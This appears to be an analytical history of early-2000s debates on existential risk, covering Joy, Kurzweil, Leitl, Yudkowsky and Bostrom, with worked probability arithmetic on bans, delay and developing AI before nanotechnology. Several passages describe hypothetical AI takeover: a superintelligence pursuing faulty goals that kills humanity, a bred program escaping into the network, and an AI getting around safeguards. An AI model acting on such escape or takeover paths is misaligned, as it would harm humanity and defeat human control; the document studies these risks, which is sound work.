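Kurzweil accepted most of Joy's description of the dangers. He later said that organisers often paired them as optimist and pessimist, but that he usually ended up defending Joy's claim that the dangers were feasible. In one such discussion, a Nobel Prize-winning biologist said that self-replicating technology was a hundred years away, because researchers had solved about 1% of the problem in the past year. Kurzweil agreed about the 1% but expected the pace to accelerate. If yearly progress kept doubling, for example, the work would take seven years (1 + 2 + 4 + 8 + 16 + 32 + 64 = 127%). Both conclusions depend on assumptions about the rate of progress, which the biologist expected to stay constant and Kurzweil expected to keep growing until the problem was solved.

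Kurzweil disagreed with Joy about the remedy. In his first published reply, in October 2000, he argued that these developments were inevitable and called for ethical guidelines and responsible oversight (Kurzweil, 2000). In *Testimony of Ray Kurzweil on the Societal Implications of Nanotechnology*, he added that nanotechnology is not a separate field that anyone could give up, and that a broad ban would push it underground, where the public would lose the benefits and the dangers would be worse.

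In his testimony, Kurzweil also began to rank the dangers, putting self-replicating biotechnology ahead of nanotechnology as the most immediate. Bioterrorists do not need drug regulators' approval, but people developing cures do, so he wanted a much higher priority for defences such as antiviral drugs. He took some comfort from software viruses, which people had kept under control by continually improving their defences. Joy's essay had already given a reason to doubt this comparison. People can clean up a network after a computer virus gets through and try again, but they could not recover from even one failure to stop a replicator that can kill everyone.

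In a July 2005 lecture, Kurzweil (2006) called nanotechnology the next major challenge. Some specialists were by then arguing that factories could make nanotechnological products without self-replicating machines. Kurzweil thought this basically true, but still considered grey goo possible. As a precaution he recommended the "broadcast architecture", in which a nanomachine lacks the full instructions for copying itself and must receive them from outside. He expected this to make nanotechnology safer than biology, because a cell carries its complete instructions. The design mainly protects against accidents, since someone who controls or breaks into the transmitter can send harmful instructions.

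Kurzweil feared a two-stage attack more than ordinary grey goo, which he said would advance slowly enough for people to see it coming and deal with it. In the first stage, the nanomachines would spread through the whole biosphere while using only one in every thousand trillion carbon atoms, too few for anyone to notice. Then, at a signal, they would all multiply where they were, so there would be no front to hold back. Going from one part in a thousand trillion to everything takes only about 50 doublings. If they doubled every 15 minutes, a rate chosen only for illustration, the second stage would last about twelve and a half hours.

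Kurzweil placed AI last in his order and considered it the most powerful of the three. In *The Singularity Is Near* (2005), he expected machines to reach human-level intelligence around 2029. He acknowledged that no protection against a hostile AI could be absolute, because safeguards such as the broadcast architecture work only against machines too stupid to get around them. He hoped AI would be embedded in human bodies and brains and would reflect human values "because it will be us". He therefore thought the best preparation was to strengthen values such as tolerance in society.

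| | Joy's timing | Joy's worst case | Kurzweil's order | Kurzweil's defence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Genetics | already in use | an engineered plague | first | antiviral drugs, developed faster |
| Nanotechnology | assemblers within about 20 years | loss of the biosphere | second | broadcast architecture, continually updated defences |
| Robotics or AI | possible by 2030 | a robot species replaces humans | third | people merge with AI and pass on their values |

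Kurzweil thought the nearest danger, from biotechnology, was the easiest to defend against, and the most powerful, from AI, had no technical defence. That ordering supports spending on antiviral drugs first. It gives less support to his confidence about the later dangers, because his answer to AI depends on people and machines merging before any separate machine becomes dangerous. Even then, some people would merge earlier than others, and human values include those of people who have used power to make others miserable.

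### Leitl's case for delay

Joy also had an ally among the Extropians, Eugene Leitl, a member of their mailing list in Munich. In October 2000 several other members pressed him to explain what he would do about the technologies he kept warning against. *Re: Let's hear Eugene's ideas* (Atkins, 2000) shows that Yudkowsky understood Leitl to expect disaster from both AI and nanotechnology, and possibly from uploading.

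Leitl answered that he had no simple solution. He thought evolution had made humans curious enough to investigate things before checking whether they were dangerous. This was once useful, because the explorer risked only his own life and his relatives shared the gains. In his view, a few technologies had changed this by letting very small decisions have enormous effects. Poison gas and nuclear warheads did so only partly, since delivering them still took a large organisation.

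He wanted to apply the established methods for managing high-risk projects, and to deal with people who refused to comply much as societies already deal with dangerous offenders. He called this "opressive, nasty, violent and responsible". He also thought enforcement would soon reach a point where it provoked more rebellion than it prevented, so it should stop well short of that. He believed most of the work could not be contained anyway, but people could reduce the number of places where a catastrophe might start during the most dangerous years. He preferred professionals to write rules for themselves, and gave Foresight early credit for doing so with its safety guidelines for nanotechnology.

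This proposal is more modest than Joy's and in some ways better, because it can be useful without stopping everyone. If ten laboratories each have an independent 5% chance of starting a catastrophe, the chance that at least one does is about 40%. Closing half of them lowers it to about 23%. Leitl also opposed regulating AI until it came near a threshold of real danger. He thought this threshold depended partly on hardware, because even perfect software could not exceed human ability on a weak enough computer. The Internet as a whole was already powerful enough, so he wanted to secure it against worms, programs that spread by themselves from machine to machine.

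Hal Finney, another list member, doubted that the matter was so urgent. He said that AI researchers had often been too optimistic, that software improved slowly and that computer speeds might level off, so superhuman AI could easily take more than twenty years. He also expected people to be generally aware of the danger well before it arrived, since useful but limited AI would reach the market first. Leitl replied that he wished he could know this, but that too much was at stake to assume it. Finney had also argued that people were evidently not clever enough to design an AI quickly. Leitl answered that evolution had produced humans without any intelligence, so programmers might breed a mind they could not have designed.

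Yudkowsky thought that none of this answered his question, which was what Leitl would count as winning. If the authorities outlawed nanotechnology, AI and uploading, how would humanity get through the dangerous period, and where would it be afterwards? Yudkowsky exaggerated Leitl's proposal, which fell well short of outlawing all three, but Leitl still needed an answer, because a delay helps only if something improves in the meantime.

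### Yudkowsky's arithmetic

The argument resumed in April 2001, when Leitl asked the others whether they habitually let their children play Russian roulette, or soccer on a minefield. He said a non-negligible probability of disaster was enough to make the attempt a very bad idea. He called Joy "right on the money", but made fun of the word "relinquishment" and asked only that everyone wait "until we're ready".

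Yudkowsky (2001), in *Re: Keeping AI at bay*, answered that nobody could eliminate existential risk and that the aim should be to minimise it. Part of his answer was that AI should come before nanotechnology, an early form of the argument for differential technological development. The rest was a calculation. Suppose that an attempt at relinquishment has a 1% chance of removing the risk and a 99% chance of failing, and that failure leaves a 60% risk because rogue groups then build AI or nanotechnology in secret. Suppose also that going ahead openly carries a 20% risk. The total risk under relinquishment is

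0.01 × 0% + 0.99 × 60% = 59.4%,

which is almost three times the risk of going ahead. He thought Joy preferred the worse gamble because he regarded a 20% risk and a 60% risk as identical total disasters, so that any chance of escaping risk entirely seemed worth taking.

The calculation is correct, but its result depends mostly on the assumed 1% chance that relinquishment would work. If that chance is p, the risk of relinquishment is (1 − p) × 60%, which equals the other policy's 20% when p is two-thirds. On Yudkowsky's other figures, then, someone who thinks relinquishment has a 70% chance of working should favour it, even without any emotional intolerance of risk.

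More generally, let g be the risk of going ahead, f the risk if relinquishment fails and s the risk that remains if it succeeds. If g lies between s and f, relinquishment breaks even when

p = (f − g) / (f − s).

In June, *Creating Friendly AI 1.0* (Yudkowsky 2001), a book-length account of how to build a benevolent AI, used the same argument with different figures. It gave relinquishment a 5% chance of avoiding the risk and a 95% chance of leading to a 90% risk, for a total risk of 85.5%, again compared with 20%. The risk if relinquishment failed had risen by half in six weeks, and Yudkowsky offered no new evidence for the change, which suggests that he meant both sets of figures only as illustrations. The table gives the break-even point for both sets and some others.

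| Inputs | Risk of going ahead | Risk if relinquishment fails | Risk if it succeeds | Chance of success needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yudkowsky, April 2001 | 20% | 60% | 0% | 67% |
| Yudkowsky, June 2001 | 20% | 90% | 0% | 78% |
| April figures, but even odds on AI | 50% | 60% | 0% | 17% |
| April figures, but failure does little harm | 20% | 25% | 0% | 20% |
| April figures, but success leaves some risk | 20% | 60% | 10% | 80% |

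The third row matters most, because in January 2000 Yudkowsky was willing to assume a 50% chance that AI would cause human extinction. On that assumption, relinquishment needs only a one-in-six chance of success. If going ahead is as risky as a failed ban, any chance of success makes the ban the better choice. The 20% may reflect Yudkowsky's growing belief that programmers could design a benevolent AI, but Leitl did not share that belief and had no reason to accept the figure. The last row supports Yudkowsky's position, because giving up AI and nanotechnology would not remove the risks of nuclear war and disease.

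Joy's essay offers little support for Yudkowsky's diagnosis of him. Joy accepted some genetic engineering and wanted to cut the world's nuclear arsenals to 100 weapons, which suggests that he did not regard every risk as equally intolerable. He favoured relinquishment because he thought that countries had done it before and could do it again. His real disagreement with Yudkowsky was over p, which neither man seriously estimated. Yudkowsky's better point was that a failed ban might be worse than no ban, which Joy had overlooked.

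The calculation also did not address the delay Leitl was asking for. Suppose waiting ten years has an even chance of cutting the risk from 20% to 10%, because people use the time well, and an even chance of raising it to 25%, because somebody reckless gets ahead. The expected risk is 17.5%, so waiting is slightly better. If the bad outcome is 35% instead, the expected risk is 22.5% and waiting is worse. Yudkowsky recognised that the dispute depended on this kind of question. He told Leitl to explain why slowing down would reduce risk, in as much detail as Yudkowsky had given when explaining why it would increase risk.

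### What it would mean to be ready

The writer Damien Broderick asked Leitl what "ready" meant. Leitl replied on 1 May that it meant reducing people's vulnerability. He expected AI to arrive suddenly because hardware was improving much faster than the software people wrote for it, so a growing share of the world's computing power was being wasted. If somebody bred a program that used this capacity well and it escaped into the network, he thought people would soon lose control and might then die as a side effect of whatever the program did to sustain itself.

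Sandberg accepted the gap between hardware and software but asked why it should close in a single jump. If hardware progress slowed for a while, companies would have a strong reason to write more efficient programs, and the gap would shrink gradually.

Leitl cited four or five decades in which the gap had kept growing, and a field he thought had settled into dogma. His main argument was that evolutionary programs can evolve better ways to search. At first they change designs at random, and on the rewirable chips he had in mind they found good solutions only for small circuits. But once the method of making changes improves, every later search goes faster, including the search for still better methods. He conceded that if unconventional programmers got impressive results early enough, everyone would rush to copy them and the explosion would not happen. He even thought an early, stupid worm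 that crashed the Internet would be good news, because the repairs would leave the network much harder to take over.

This answer creates a problem for his policy, because if the danger comes from unused computing power, holding back AI research while hardware keeps improving makes the eventual jump larger. A delay would reduce the risk only if people also slowed hardware progress, or secured the networks faster than the unused capacity grew. In October Leitl had proposed securing the networks, but he gave no reason to expect that this would keep pace.

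His long-term answer was uploading. If people gradually turned themselves into software, they would become indistinguishable from the AIs and no longer be at their mercy. He saw that the first people to upload might grow impatient with everyone else, "in which case we're dead meat, too". He also expected uploads to take longer than AI, because a copied brain would have to simulate its neurons in detail and would run many orders of magnitude slower than a mind that had evolved on the same hardware. Delay was meant to allow time to close that gap, though he did not say how long that would take.

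## Nick Bostrom's ordered list of extinction risks, 2001–2003

When Yudkowsky did his arithmetic on relinquishment in April 2001, he called planetary dangers "existential" risks, credited the term to Bostrom and asked him whether his paper on them was out yet. On 12 May Bostrom told the Extropians that he had a presentable version. *Existential Risks* appeared in the *Journal of Evolution and Technology* in March 2002, while Bostrom was at Yale University. In it he listed eleven ways for intelligent life to end suddenly in order of probability, whereas Joy had not ranked his three dangers. Bostrom placed the deliberate misuse of nanotechnology first and a badly programmed superintelligence fourth.

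### Bangs, crunches, shrieks and whimpers

Bostrom sorted risks by scope (how many people a disaster affects) and intensity (how badly it affects each of them). An existential risk is both global in scope and terminal in intensity. A thinner ozone layer would harm the whole world, but people could cope with it. Genocide is terminal for its victims, but he called it local because the rest of humanity survives.

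Bostrom thought existential risks needed separate treatment because nobody can learn from a disaster that leaves no survivors. People developed their institutions and habits of fear through experience with smaller disasters. Reducing the risk also benefits everyone, including those who pay nothing towards it, so markets may provide too little protection. For anyone who cares about future generations, the loss would also be much greater.

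He then divided existential disasters by their outcome. A "bang" is a sudden disaster that wipes out Earth-originating intelligent life. His other three categories refer to posthumanity, a society of beings with far greater abilities and much longer lives than ours. In a "crunch", people survive but never reach that stage. In a "shriek", some form of posthumanity arises but realises only a narrow part of what is possible and desirable. In a "whimper", a posthuman civilisation gradually and irrevocably loses almost everything we value.

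Bostrom thought a crunch much less likely than a bang. He gave the shrieks "substantial probability", but did not compare them with the bangs.

### The order of the bangs

| Place | Scenario | How it would happen |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Deliberate misuse of nanotechnology | Somebody releases replicators that destroy the biosphere, or states fight a war with nanotechnological weapons |
| 2 | Nuclear holocaust | An all-out war kills everyone or brings down civilisation for good |
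| 3 | Simulation shutdown | We live in a computer simulation, and whoever runs it stops it |
| 4 | Badly programmed superintelligence | Its makers give it goals that lead it to kill everyone |
| 5 | Genetically engineered biological agent | A tyrant, terrorist or lunatic releases a doomsday virus |
| 6 | Accidental misuse of nanotechnology | Replicators escape and consume the biosphere (grey goo) |
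| 7 | Something unforeseen | A catch-all for dangers nobody has imagined |
| 8 | Physics disasters | A particle accelerator sets off some unknown and fatal process |
| 9 | Naturally occurring disease | A new germ spreads through travel, the food trade and crowded cities |
| 10 | Asteroid or comet impact | A body more than 1 km across, and probably 3–10 km, hits Earth |
| 11 | Runaway global warming | Warming feeds on itself, as may have happened on Venus |

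Bostrom intended the order "more to provide a basis for further discussion than to make any firm assertions". He attached no probabilities to the entries, so the list does not show how much more likely he thought one risk was than another.

Bostrom ranked the malicious use of replicators first largely because he thought they would be considerably easier to build than an active shield against them, so there would probably be a period when people could attack but could not protect themselves. One person could release replicators that ate the biosphere, poisoned it, burned it or blocked out the sunlight. Bostrom agreed with Joy that the work would not require rare materials or large factories, and thought this would make it hard to regulate. Drawing on Gubrud's work, he also feared an arms race between states, even if defences came first. The ranking depends just as much on whether such machines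 are possible. Bostrom did not estimate how likely that was, and Smalley thought they were impossible.

Bostrom ranked nuclear war second, although he was not sure it could kill everyone. He argued that this uncertainty was enough to make it an existential risk. Scientists did not understand its effects on the climate well, and future arms races might produce bigger arsenals than the Cold War had. The world had about 2,000 tons of plutonium, roughly ten times the amount in its warheads. Survivors might also fall back into stone-age conditions and die out later. These points do not explain why he ranked nuclear war above a superintelligence or an engineered virus. Perhaps he was considering how likely a war was, since he mentioned a report that President Kennedy once put the chance of one at between a third and a half. But he also called nuclear war and asteroids "mere preludes" to the dangers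 of the twenty-first century, which is hard to reconcile with ranking nuclear war second.

Bostrom's third risk was that we live in a computer simulation and somebody switches it off. Future civilisations with vast computing power might simulate their own past many times. If one of them ran 1,000 such simulations, each with as many people as the original, only one mind in 1,001 would be an original. People who cannot tell which kind they are should then take seriously the chance that they are simulated. Bostrom thought it would be intellectually dishonest to leave this risk out before anyone had refuted the argument. But the argument covers only whether we are in a simulation, and the ranking also depends on how likely somebody is to switch it off, which he did not estimate.

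In a single paragraph on superintelligence, Bostrom wrote that people might mistakenly give the first superintelligence goals that lead it to annihilate humankind, if its intellectual advantage gave it the power to do so. In his example, somebody asks it to solve a mathematical problem, and it turns all the matter in the solar system into a giant calculating device, killing the person who asked. The mistake is to make a final goal of something meant only as a means. Bostrom did not discuss how likely programmers were to make this mistake, but he did not consider superintelligence remote. *Taking Intelligent Machines Seriously*, his reply to critics in the journal *Futures*, defended giving a substantial probability to machines outsmarting humans within 50 years.

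Bostrom ranked engineered disease fifth and gave a recent example. Australian researchers trying to make a contraceptive virus for mice had accidentally created a form of mousepox that killed every unvaccinated mouse it infected and half of the vaccinated ones. Scientists suspected that a similar change would make human smallpox deadlier, and the work was soon published in the open literature. Bostrom saw no guarantee that vaccines would keep up. He did not explain why he ranked engineered disease below assemblers, even though genetic engineering already existed and assemblers did not. He may have thought that a virus would probably leave survivors somewhere, while machines that ate the biosphere would not.

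Bostrom's clearest explanation of why one entry should rank below another concerns grey goo, which he put sixth because engineers can prevent accidents. They could avoid self-replication, keep the machines in sealed containers, make them depend on a chemical that does not occur in the wild, or design them so that almost any copying error stops them from working. He worried that armies might not allow such precautions, and he drew a comparison with nuclear technology. Reactors cannot destroy the planet, but the same technology led to arsenals on hair-trigger alert, which could start a war by accident.

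Asteroid impact, which Bostrom ranked tenth, is the only one of the lower entries with a measured frequency. An object at least 1 km across hits Earth about once in 500,000 years, a chance of about 0.02% per century, but most such objects would probably be too small to cause extinction.

In February 2002 Finney told the Extropians that if humanity were extinct a century later, he would suspect ecosystem collapse, a biotechnology disaster, an epidemic, nanotechnology or runaway AI, but he was unsure how to rank them. Brian Atkins of the Singularity Institute referred him to Bostrom's paper as one of the more definitive works in the area, and did not object to AI's fourth place in it.

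### Why nanotechnology takes up more of the paper

The two nanotechnology entries total nearly 600 words, while the superintelligence entry has about 90. Nanotechnology is also the main example in Bostrom's discussion of when a country might be justified in using force against another. In his scenario, a leading laboratory has just built an assembler, designs for dangerous replicators are already on the Internet, and other laboratories are close behind. Most countries agree to limit what assemblers may do until defences are ready, but a few refuse. Bostrom thought the others should first try persuasion and pressure, then use force if nothing else worked. He compared unregulated development to firing several nuclear missiles in random directions. Because he wanted only temporary limits, his proposal is closer to Leitl's policy of delay than to Joy's relinquishment, but it allows for military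 enforcement. He did not work through a similar case for a country about to build an unsafe superintelligence.

This difference partly reflects Bostrom's first audience, the nanotechnology enthusiasts at the Foresight Institute. In *Paper Analyzes Human Extinction Scenarios*, a note for the institute's website, he mentioned that he had given particular attention to destructive uses of nanotechnology and wondered whether his paper might become a Foresight white paper.

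The available literature probably mattered too. On the dangers of nanotechnology, Bostrom could cite Drexler's book, Freitas's calculations, Gubrud's paper, Foresight's safety guidelines and several works on regulation. He cited only a draft by Yudkowsky for further analysis of how a superintelligence might get the wrong goals. Writers had worked out the nanotechnology scenario in much more detail, but that does not make it more probable, so the length of each entry is weak evidence of how Bostrom compared the two risks.

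### Superintelligence outside the list of bangs

Fourth place covers only cases in which a superintelligence causes sudden extinction. Superhuman intelligence also appears in all three shrieks that Bostrom named, which he again listed roughly in order of probability.

Bostrom's first shriek is an upload that gets out of control. If uploading comes before human-level AI, someone could give one uploaded person more hardware or a better design. After a hard takeoff, the upload could prevent others from uploading and arrange the world to suit itself. The next shriek is a superintelligence that takes over and carries out the faulty goals its makers gave it. The last is a repressive world government, which a small group might establish if it controlled the first superintelligence and could choose its goals.

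Machine intelligence is also part of the main whimper. Uploads and AIs could copy themselves almost instantly, so they could evolve much faster than people do. Those that spent some of their resources on play or other things we value might lose out to those that spent everything on growth. Bostrom thought that preventing this might require a single highest-level authority, such as a democratic world government or a friendly superintelligence.

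The fourth bang is also hard to classify, because on a literal reading of Bostrom's definitions it might be another shriek. A bang ends all intelligent life that began on Earth, but a superintelligence that killed every human would itself be intelligent life from Earth. Will MacAskill and Guive Assadi rely on this distinction in *Beyond Existential Risk* (2026) when they note that an AI revolution could cause human extinction without ending the civilisation that humans started.

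Adding these entries together would give a fairer measure of the danger from superintelligence. The probabilities can be added if each is the chance that history ends in that particular way, because history can end only once. If each is instead the chance that a danger would prove fatal assuming nothing else happened first, adding them overstates the total risk. For example, two independent dangers of 30% each leave a 49% chance of survival, but addition would suggest 40%.

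Nanotechnology also has more than one entry. Let N be the chance of extinction through its deliberate misuse, G the chance of extinction through grey goo, A the chance of extinction through a badly programmed superintelligence and S the combined chance of the shrieks that superintelligence causes. Superintelligence is then the greater danger if

A + S > N + G.

If N is 6%, A is 3% and G is 1% (invented figures that follow Bostrom's order), superintelligence overtakes nanotechnology once S is above 4%. A "substantial" probability could well be that large, but some of it might come from governments that took power without any superintelligence. Some disasters also have two causes. Bostrom expected that a runaway upload could perfect nanotechnological designs, and a death from those designs could be attributed to either technology.

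A reader can therefore accept the whole list of bangs and still think that AI is the greatest existential risk. Bostrom did not calculate a total for AI. In a later paper, *Existential Risk*, he named advanced biotechnology, molecular nanotechnology and machine intelligence as sources of significant risk without ranking them.

### The total risk

Bostrom described a direct and an indirect way of estimating humanity's chances of survival. The direct method is to give each disaster a probability and subtract the sum from one. Doing this well requires knowing, for instance, how much harder it is to build a planetary defence than a destructive nanobot, or how long regulators could keep assemblers away from malicious people.

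The indirect method starts from general facts about our situation. We see no sign of alien civilisations, so at least one step between an Earth-like planet and a civilisation that visibly colonises space must be extremely improbable. If that step lies ahead of us, perhaps almost every civilisation with our level of technology destroys itself. Bostrom thought the step could easily lie in the past, for example at the origin of life, so he could infer little about our prospects from this argument. He said that finding independently evolved life on another planet would be bad news, because it would suggest that the early steps are easy. He also considered Leslie's use of the doomsday argument a mistake. He took little reassurance from our survival so far, because observers can only find themselves on a planet where life has survived, however often it dies out on others.

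Bostrom concluded that it would be misguided to put the chance of an existential disaster below 25%, and that the best estimate might be considerably higher. He called this a subjective opinion and did not show how he reached it. The figure has no time limit and includes crunches, shrieks and whimpers, so it is not comparable with Leslie's estimates of extinction within five centuries. The indirect arguments mostly concern this total, which could rise from 25% to 50% without changing the order of the list.

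Bostrom's warning about "good-story bias" is relevant to the order of his list. People judge what is plausible partly from films and novels, and few films show humanity dying out suddenly, without warning or a fight, because that would be dull to watch. He therefore suggested giving more weight to boring disasters and less to exciting ones. He thought it extremely unlikely that an army of roughly human-level robots would exterminate humanity in a conventional war, although the idea was common in the media.

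Bostrom did not apply this correction to his own list, and its effect on the ranking is hard to predict. Madmen with doomsday devices are common in fiction, which counts against the first entry. The fourth entry might move up, because a machine that dismantles the solar system to finish a calculation makes a poor story. But stories about machines that turn on their makers are also popular, so a sceptic could use the same bias to rank AI lower.

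### Maxipok and *Astronomical Waste*

Bostrom proposed a rule of thumb for responding to these risks, "maxipok", which is to maximise the probability of an okay outcome, meaning any outcome without an existential disaster. He contrasted it with maximin, which is to pick the action whose worst possible result is least bad. No action removes every existential risk, so the worst possible result is always extinction, and Bostrom joked that under maximin everyone should therefore start partying.

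Under maxipok, preventing a shriek is as important as preventing a bang. Someone following the rule should therefore count everything that safer AI would prevent, which is a reason to add together the entries for superintelligence. Like Yudkowsky's "navigation", the rule also depends on how much an action can change a probability. Bostrom wrote in a footnote that a million dollars could make a vast difference to research on existential risks but would be "like a drop in the ocean" if spent on world peace.

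In *Astronomical Waste*, Bostrom (2003) argued that utilitarians should put reducing existential risk ahead of other goals. Advanced technology could support an enormous number of happy people throughout the reachable universe, so each year of delay prevents many possible lives. Bostrom still concluded that people should maximise the safety of technological development rather than its speed, because the probability of ever reaching that future matters more than the date.

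A simple calculation shows why. Suppose that a civilisation could use the universe for T years, that its chance of getting there is P and that a delay lasts d years. The expected share of the possible value is

P × (1 − d/T).

If T is a billion years, a one-year delay loses a billionth of the value, so raising P from 75% to 76% is worth a delay of about 13 million years. Even a small gain in safety outweighs any delay people were likely to cause.

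In this calculation, reducing the risk of extinction by one percentage point is worth the same whether the risk comes from AI, nuclear war or anything else. *Astronomical Waste* therefore treats existential risks as more important than almost everything else, but it gives no reason to rank one above another.

People who care mainly about those already alive may reject the conclusion. Bostrom had pointed out in the 2002 paper that about 150,000 people die every day, or some 55 million a year. He left open whether a good future has to include most of the people alive now, but wrote that if it does, a long delay would itself be a shriek. This was a practical question for the many transhumanists who hoped to live indefinitely.

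### Objections to the categories

In *A proposed adjustment to the astronomical waste argument*, Beckstead (2013) agreed that humanity's long-term potential is extremely important but argued that Bostrom had not shown that reducing existential risk is the best way to improve it. Other actions might also change the distant future. In *Beyond Existential Risk*, MacAskill and Assadi give the example of a world government that would remove a 1% risk of extinction but make all later civilisation 5% less valuable. Bostrom's maxipok rule favours creating this government, although doing so would reduce the expected value of the future from 99% of the possible total to 95%.

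Bostrom responded to this kind of case by saying that his concept is most useful if likely futures are either very good or very bad. He also suggested that many sufficiently good civilisations would gradually approach the best possible one. In an online discussion of *Against Maxipok*, a post based on MacAskill and Assadi's article, a commenter gave a different defence of the rule, arguing that most permanent changes for the worse would leave less than a tenth of the value and so would count as existential catastrophes anyway. MacAskill and Assadi doubt that futures divide neatly into very good and very bad, because a permanent dictator might want almost anything and groups with different values might share out space between them.

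This dispute affects AI's place more than nanotechnology's. Replicators that eat the biosphere leave almost nothing of value, so they count under any threshold. A superintelligence with slightly wrong goals, or one controlled by a small group, might leave 5%, 50% or 95% of what was possible, and Bostrom did not say how large a loss counts as "drastic". Greaves (2023), in *Concepts of existential catastrophe*, found it still unclear what "existential catastrophe" means, and examined whether to define it by a loss of potential or a loss of expected value. AI could easily move to the top of the list under a loose threshold, because a strict one excludes most of its shrieks.

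In *Endgame Philosophy*, a chapter of *Calamity Theory*, Joshua Schuster and Derek Woods attack the categories on moral grounds. Bostrom wrote that, from the standpoint of humankind as a whole, even the worst wars and epidemics were "mere ripples on the surface of the great sea of life". Schuster and Woods find this callous, and think his threshold is too high to be useful, because nobody would be left to confirm that an event had met it. They also argue that people who commit genocide want to remake humanity permanently, which comes close to Bostrom's definition of existential risk. They complain that he ranks the bangs by probability without calculating any probabilities, and find it curious, after the coronavirus pandemic, that he puts natural disease and warming so near the bottom.

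Much of this criticism can be answered. Bostrom stated that a disaster he called endurable could still be unacceptable and important. A regime that permanently remade humanity by force would fall under his categories of crunches or shrieks. The pandemic is weak evidence against his order because he ranked the chance that a disease kills everyone, and even a very deadly pandemic usually leaves most people alive. But the critics are right about the missing calculations, and his caveat only partly excuses the omission.

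Their best objection is to his standard of success. By his definition, people who lived well for a billion years without becoming posthuman would have suffered an existential disaster. Bostrom acknowledged that a failure to develop technological civilisation would also count as one. Anyone who would be content with such a future has reason to distrust his framework as a guide to relinquishment, because it defines a permanent halt to progress as a disaster.

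Bostrom could reply that the bangs do not depend on this standard, because almost everyone agrees that extinction would be bad. A reader who rejects posthumanity as a goal can keep the list of bangs and drop the crunch in which people merely stay human. That reader would probably still fear a superintelligence with faulty goals or a dictator who controlled one, so most of the AI risk that Bostrom's fourth-place entry leaves out would remain.

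## The argument for developing superintelligence before nanotechnology, 2001–2002

In *Creating Friendly AI* (June 2001), Yudkowsky cited Bostrom's list of bangs and noted that it ranked badly programmed superintelligence fourth of eleven. He still recommended developing AI before the other dangerous technologies, as did Bostrom in the policy section of his own paper. This was consistent with the list, which ranked dangers by how likely they were to kill everyone, while the recommendation concerned which technology to develop first. Their agreement is not independent evidence, since each cited the other's work.

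Yudkowsky's 1999 argument for racing to build superintelligence before nanotechnology depended on his forecast dates. The new argument compares developing superintelligence first with developing nanotechnology first, and does not require a forecast of which would arrive first.

### How the argument works

Yudkowsky believed that AI was intrinsically safer than nanotechnology, but called this "logically beside the point". His argument depended on how much success with one technology would reduce the risk from the other. People who had built a safe AI could use it to manage nanotechnology, but people who had safely developed nanotechnology would still face most of the risk from AI. He therefore thought AI should come first, even if it was no safer.

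Bostrom argued that a superintelligence could help by advising people on policy and would speed up nanotechnology, so that less time would pass between the first dangerous replicators and a working defence against them. He thought that having nanotechnology first would do little to make superintelligence safer. In *Ethical Issues in Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, Bostrom (2003) argued that if nanotechnology comes first, people have to survive both technologies, but if superintelligence comes first, they may avoid the danger from nanotechnology. He concluded that the overall risk would be lowest if people built superintelligence "with great care, as soon as possible".

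Neither man attached numbers to the argument. The figures in this example are invented.

| | AI first | Nanotechnology first |
|---|---|---|
| Risk from the first technology | 30% | 40% |
| Risk from the second, if people survive the first | 5% | 28% |
| Chance of surviving both | 0.70 × 0.95 = 66.5% | 0.60 × 0.72 = 43.2% |

The argument doesn't depend on AI being intrinsically safer than nanotechnology. Adding 20 percentage points to both AI risks raises them to 50% and 48%, which makes AI more dangerous than nanotechnology. Developing AI first still gives a 47.5% chance of survival, compared with 31.2% for the other order.

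In general, let a and n be the risks from AI and nanotechnology when each comes first, and a′ and n′ the risks when each comes second. AI should come first if

(1 − n′) / (1 − n) > (1 − a′) / (1 − a).

In the table, the left side is 1.58 and the right side is 1.03, so safe AI improves the odds of surviving nanotechnology by about 58%, while safe nanotechnology improves the odds of surviving AI by about 3%. If neither technology helped with the other, both sides would equal 1 and the order would not matter, however dangerous either technology was.

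Yudkowsky compared how much each technology would reduce the risk from the other. This usually gives the same answer as comparing how many times each would multiply the chance of surviving the other, but it can give the wrong one if AI is extremely dangerous. Suppose safe AI would cut the nanotechnology risk from 20% to 5%, while safe nanotechnology would cut the AI risk only from 95% to 90%. The first reduction is three times as large, but the second doubles the chance of surviving AI. Developing nanotechnology first then gives an 8% chance of surviving both, against 4.75% for AI first. Someone who expects AI to kill everyone should therefore first develop whatever improves the chance of surviving AI, even slightly.

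The two halves of Bostrom's advice can also conflict, because people who hurry may take less care. If haste raises the AI risk in the table from 30% to 60%, the chance of survival with AI first falls to 38%, below the 43.2% for nanotechnology first. On these figures, developing AI first is the better order only if the AI risk stays below about 54.5%.

### Whether people have to face AI at all

Bostrom assumed that people would eventually have to face the dangers of superintelligence. He thought it was probably impossible to prevent the development of a feasible technology with large commercial potential, at least in a world with many independent powers and limited surveillance. An imperfect ban may be good enough for chemicals that destroy ozone, but a single breach could be fatal if the ban covers replicators that can live in the wild.

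Yudkowsky considered a ban on AI even less realistic. As computers kept improving, the ability to build AI would spread from countries that ignored the ban to smaller groups, and eventually to a lone hacker in a basement. He told anyone who hoped to stop the progress of computing to abolish nuclear weapons first, as a test case.

The more dangerous someone thinks AI is, the more the argument depends on this assumption that AI is unavoidable. With the original figures, developing AI first is better even if nobody would build it after nanotechnology, because it gives a 66.5% chance of survival, compared with 60% for nanotechnology alone. With AI risks of 50% and 48%, developing AI first is better only if there is more than about a 43% chance that somebody would build it later anyway.

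*Notes on Differential Technological Development* (Nielsen 2024), a line-by-line commentary on Bostrom's passage, argues that the passage is too dismissive of partial bans. Nielsen compares such bans to the locks on his house, which would not stop a determined burglar but are still worth having. He thinks public opposition has plausibly stopped or long delayed some kinds of nuclear technology by making them too expensive to develop, so commercial potential depends partly on public opinion. Bostrom's own advice to develop surveillance also weakens his assumption. He recommended it because it would make regulation easier to enforce, and it might make a ban on AI easier to enforce too.

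The argument also assumes that nanotechnology is coming. If Smalley was right that assemblers are impossible, people who hurry to build AI accept its risk without gaining any protection from grey goo. This objection is weaker against Bostrom's version than against Yudkowsky's comparison with nanotechnology, because Bostrom expected superintelligence to reduce a broad range of threats. Even without nanotechnology, it might help against engineered diseases or nuclear war.

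### Whether waiting makes safe AI easier

Yudkowsky thought the risk from AI would grow with time, although postponing AI could reduce it if safety research advanced while AI remained out of reach. In March 2001 a single chip performed about a billion operations per second, and that number doubled every couple of years. Forecasters usually drew computing power as a rising curve and expected somebody to create AI when it reached the power of a human brain. Yudkowsky instead imagined a line showing how intelligent a researcher has to be to create AI, which falls because extra computing power makes the task easier. Peaks below the line represent the abilities of the leading AI projects, and AI arrives when the line falls to the highest peak.

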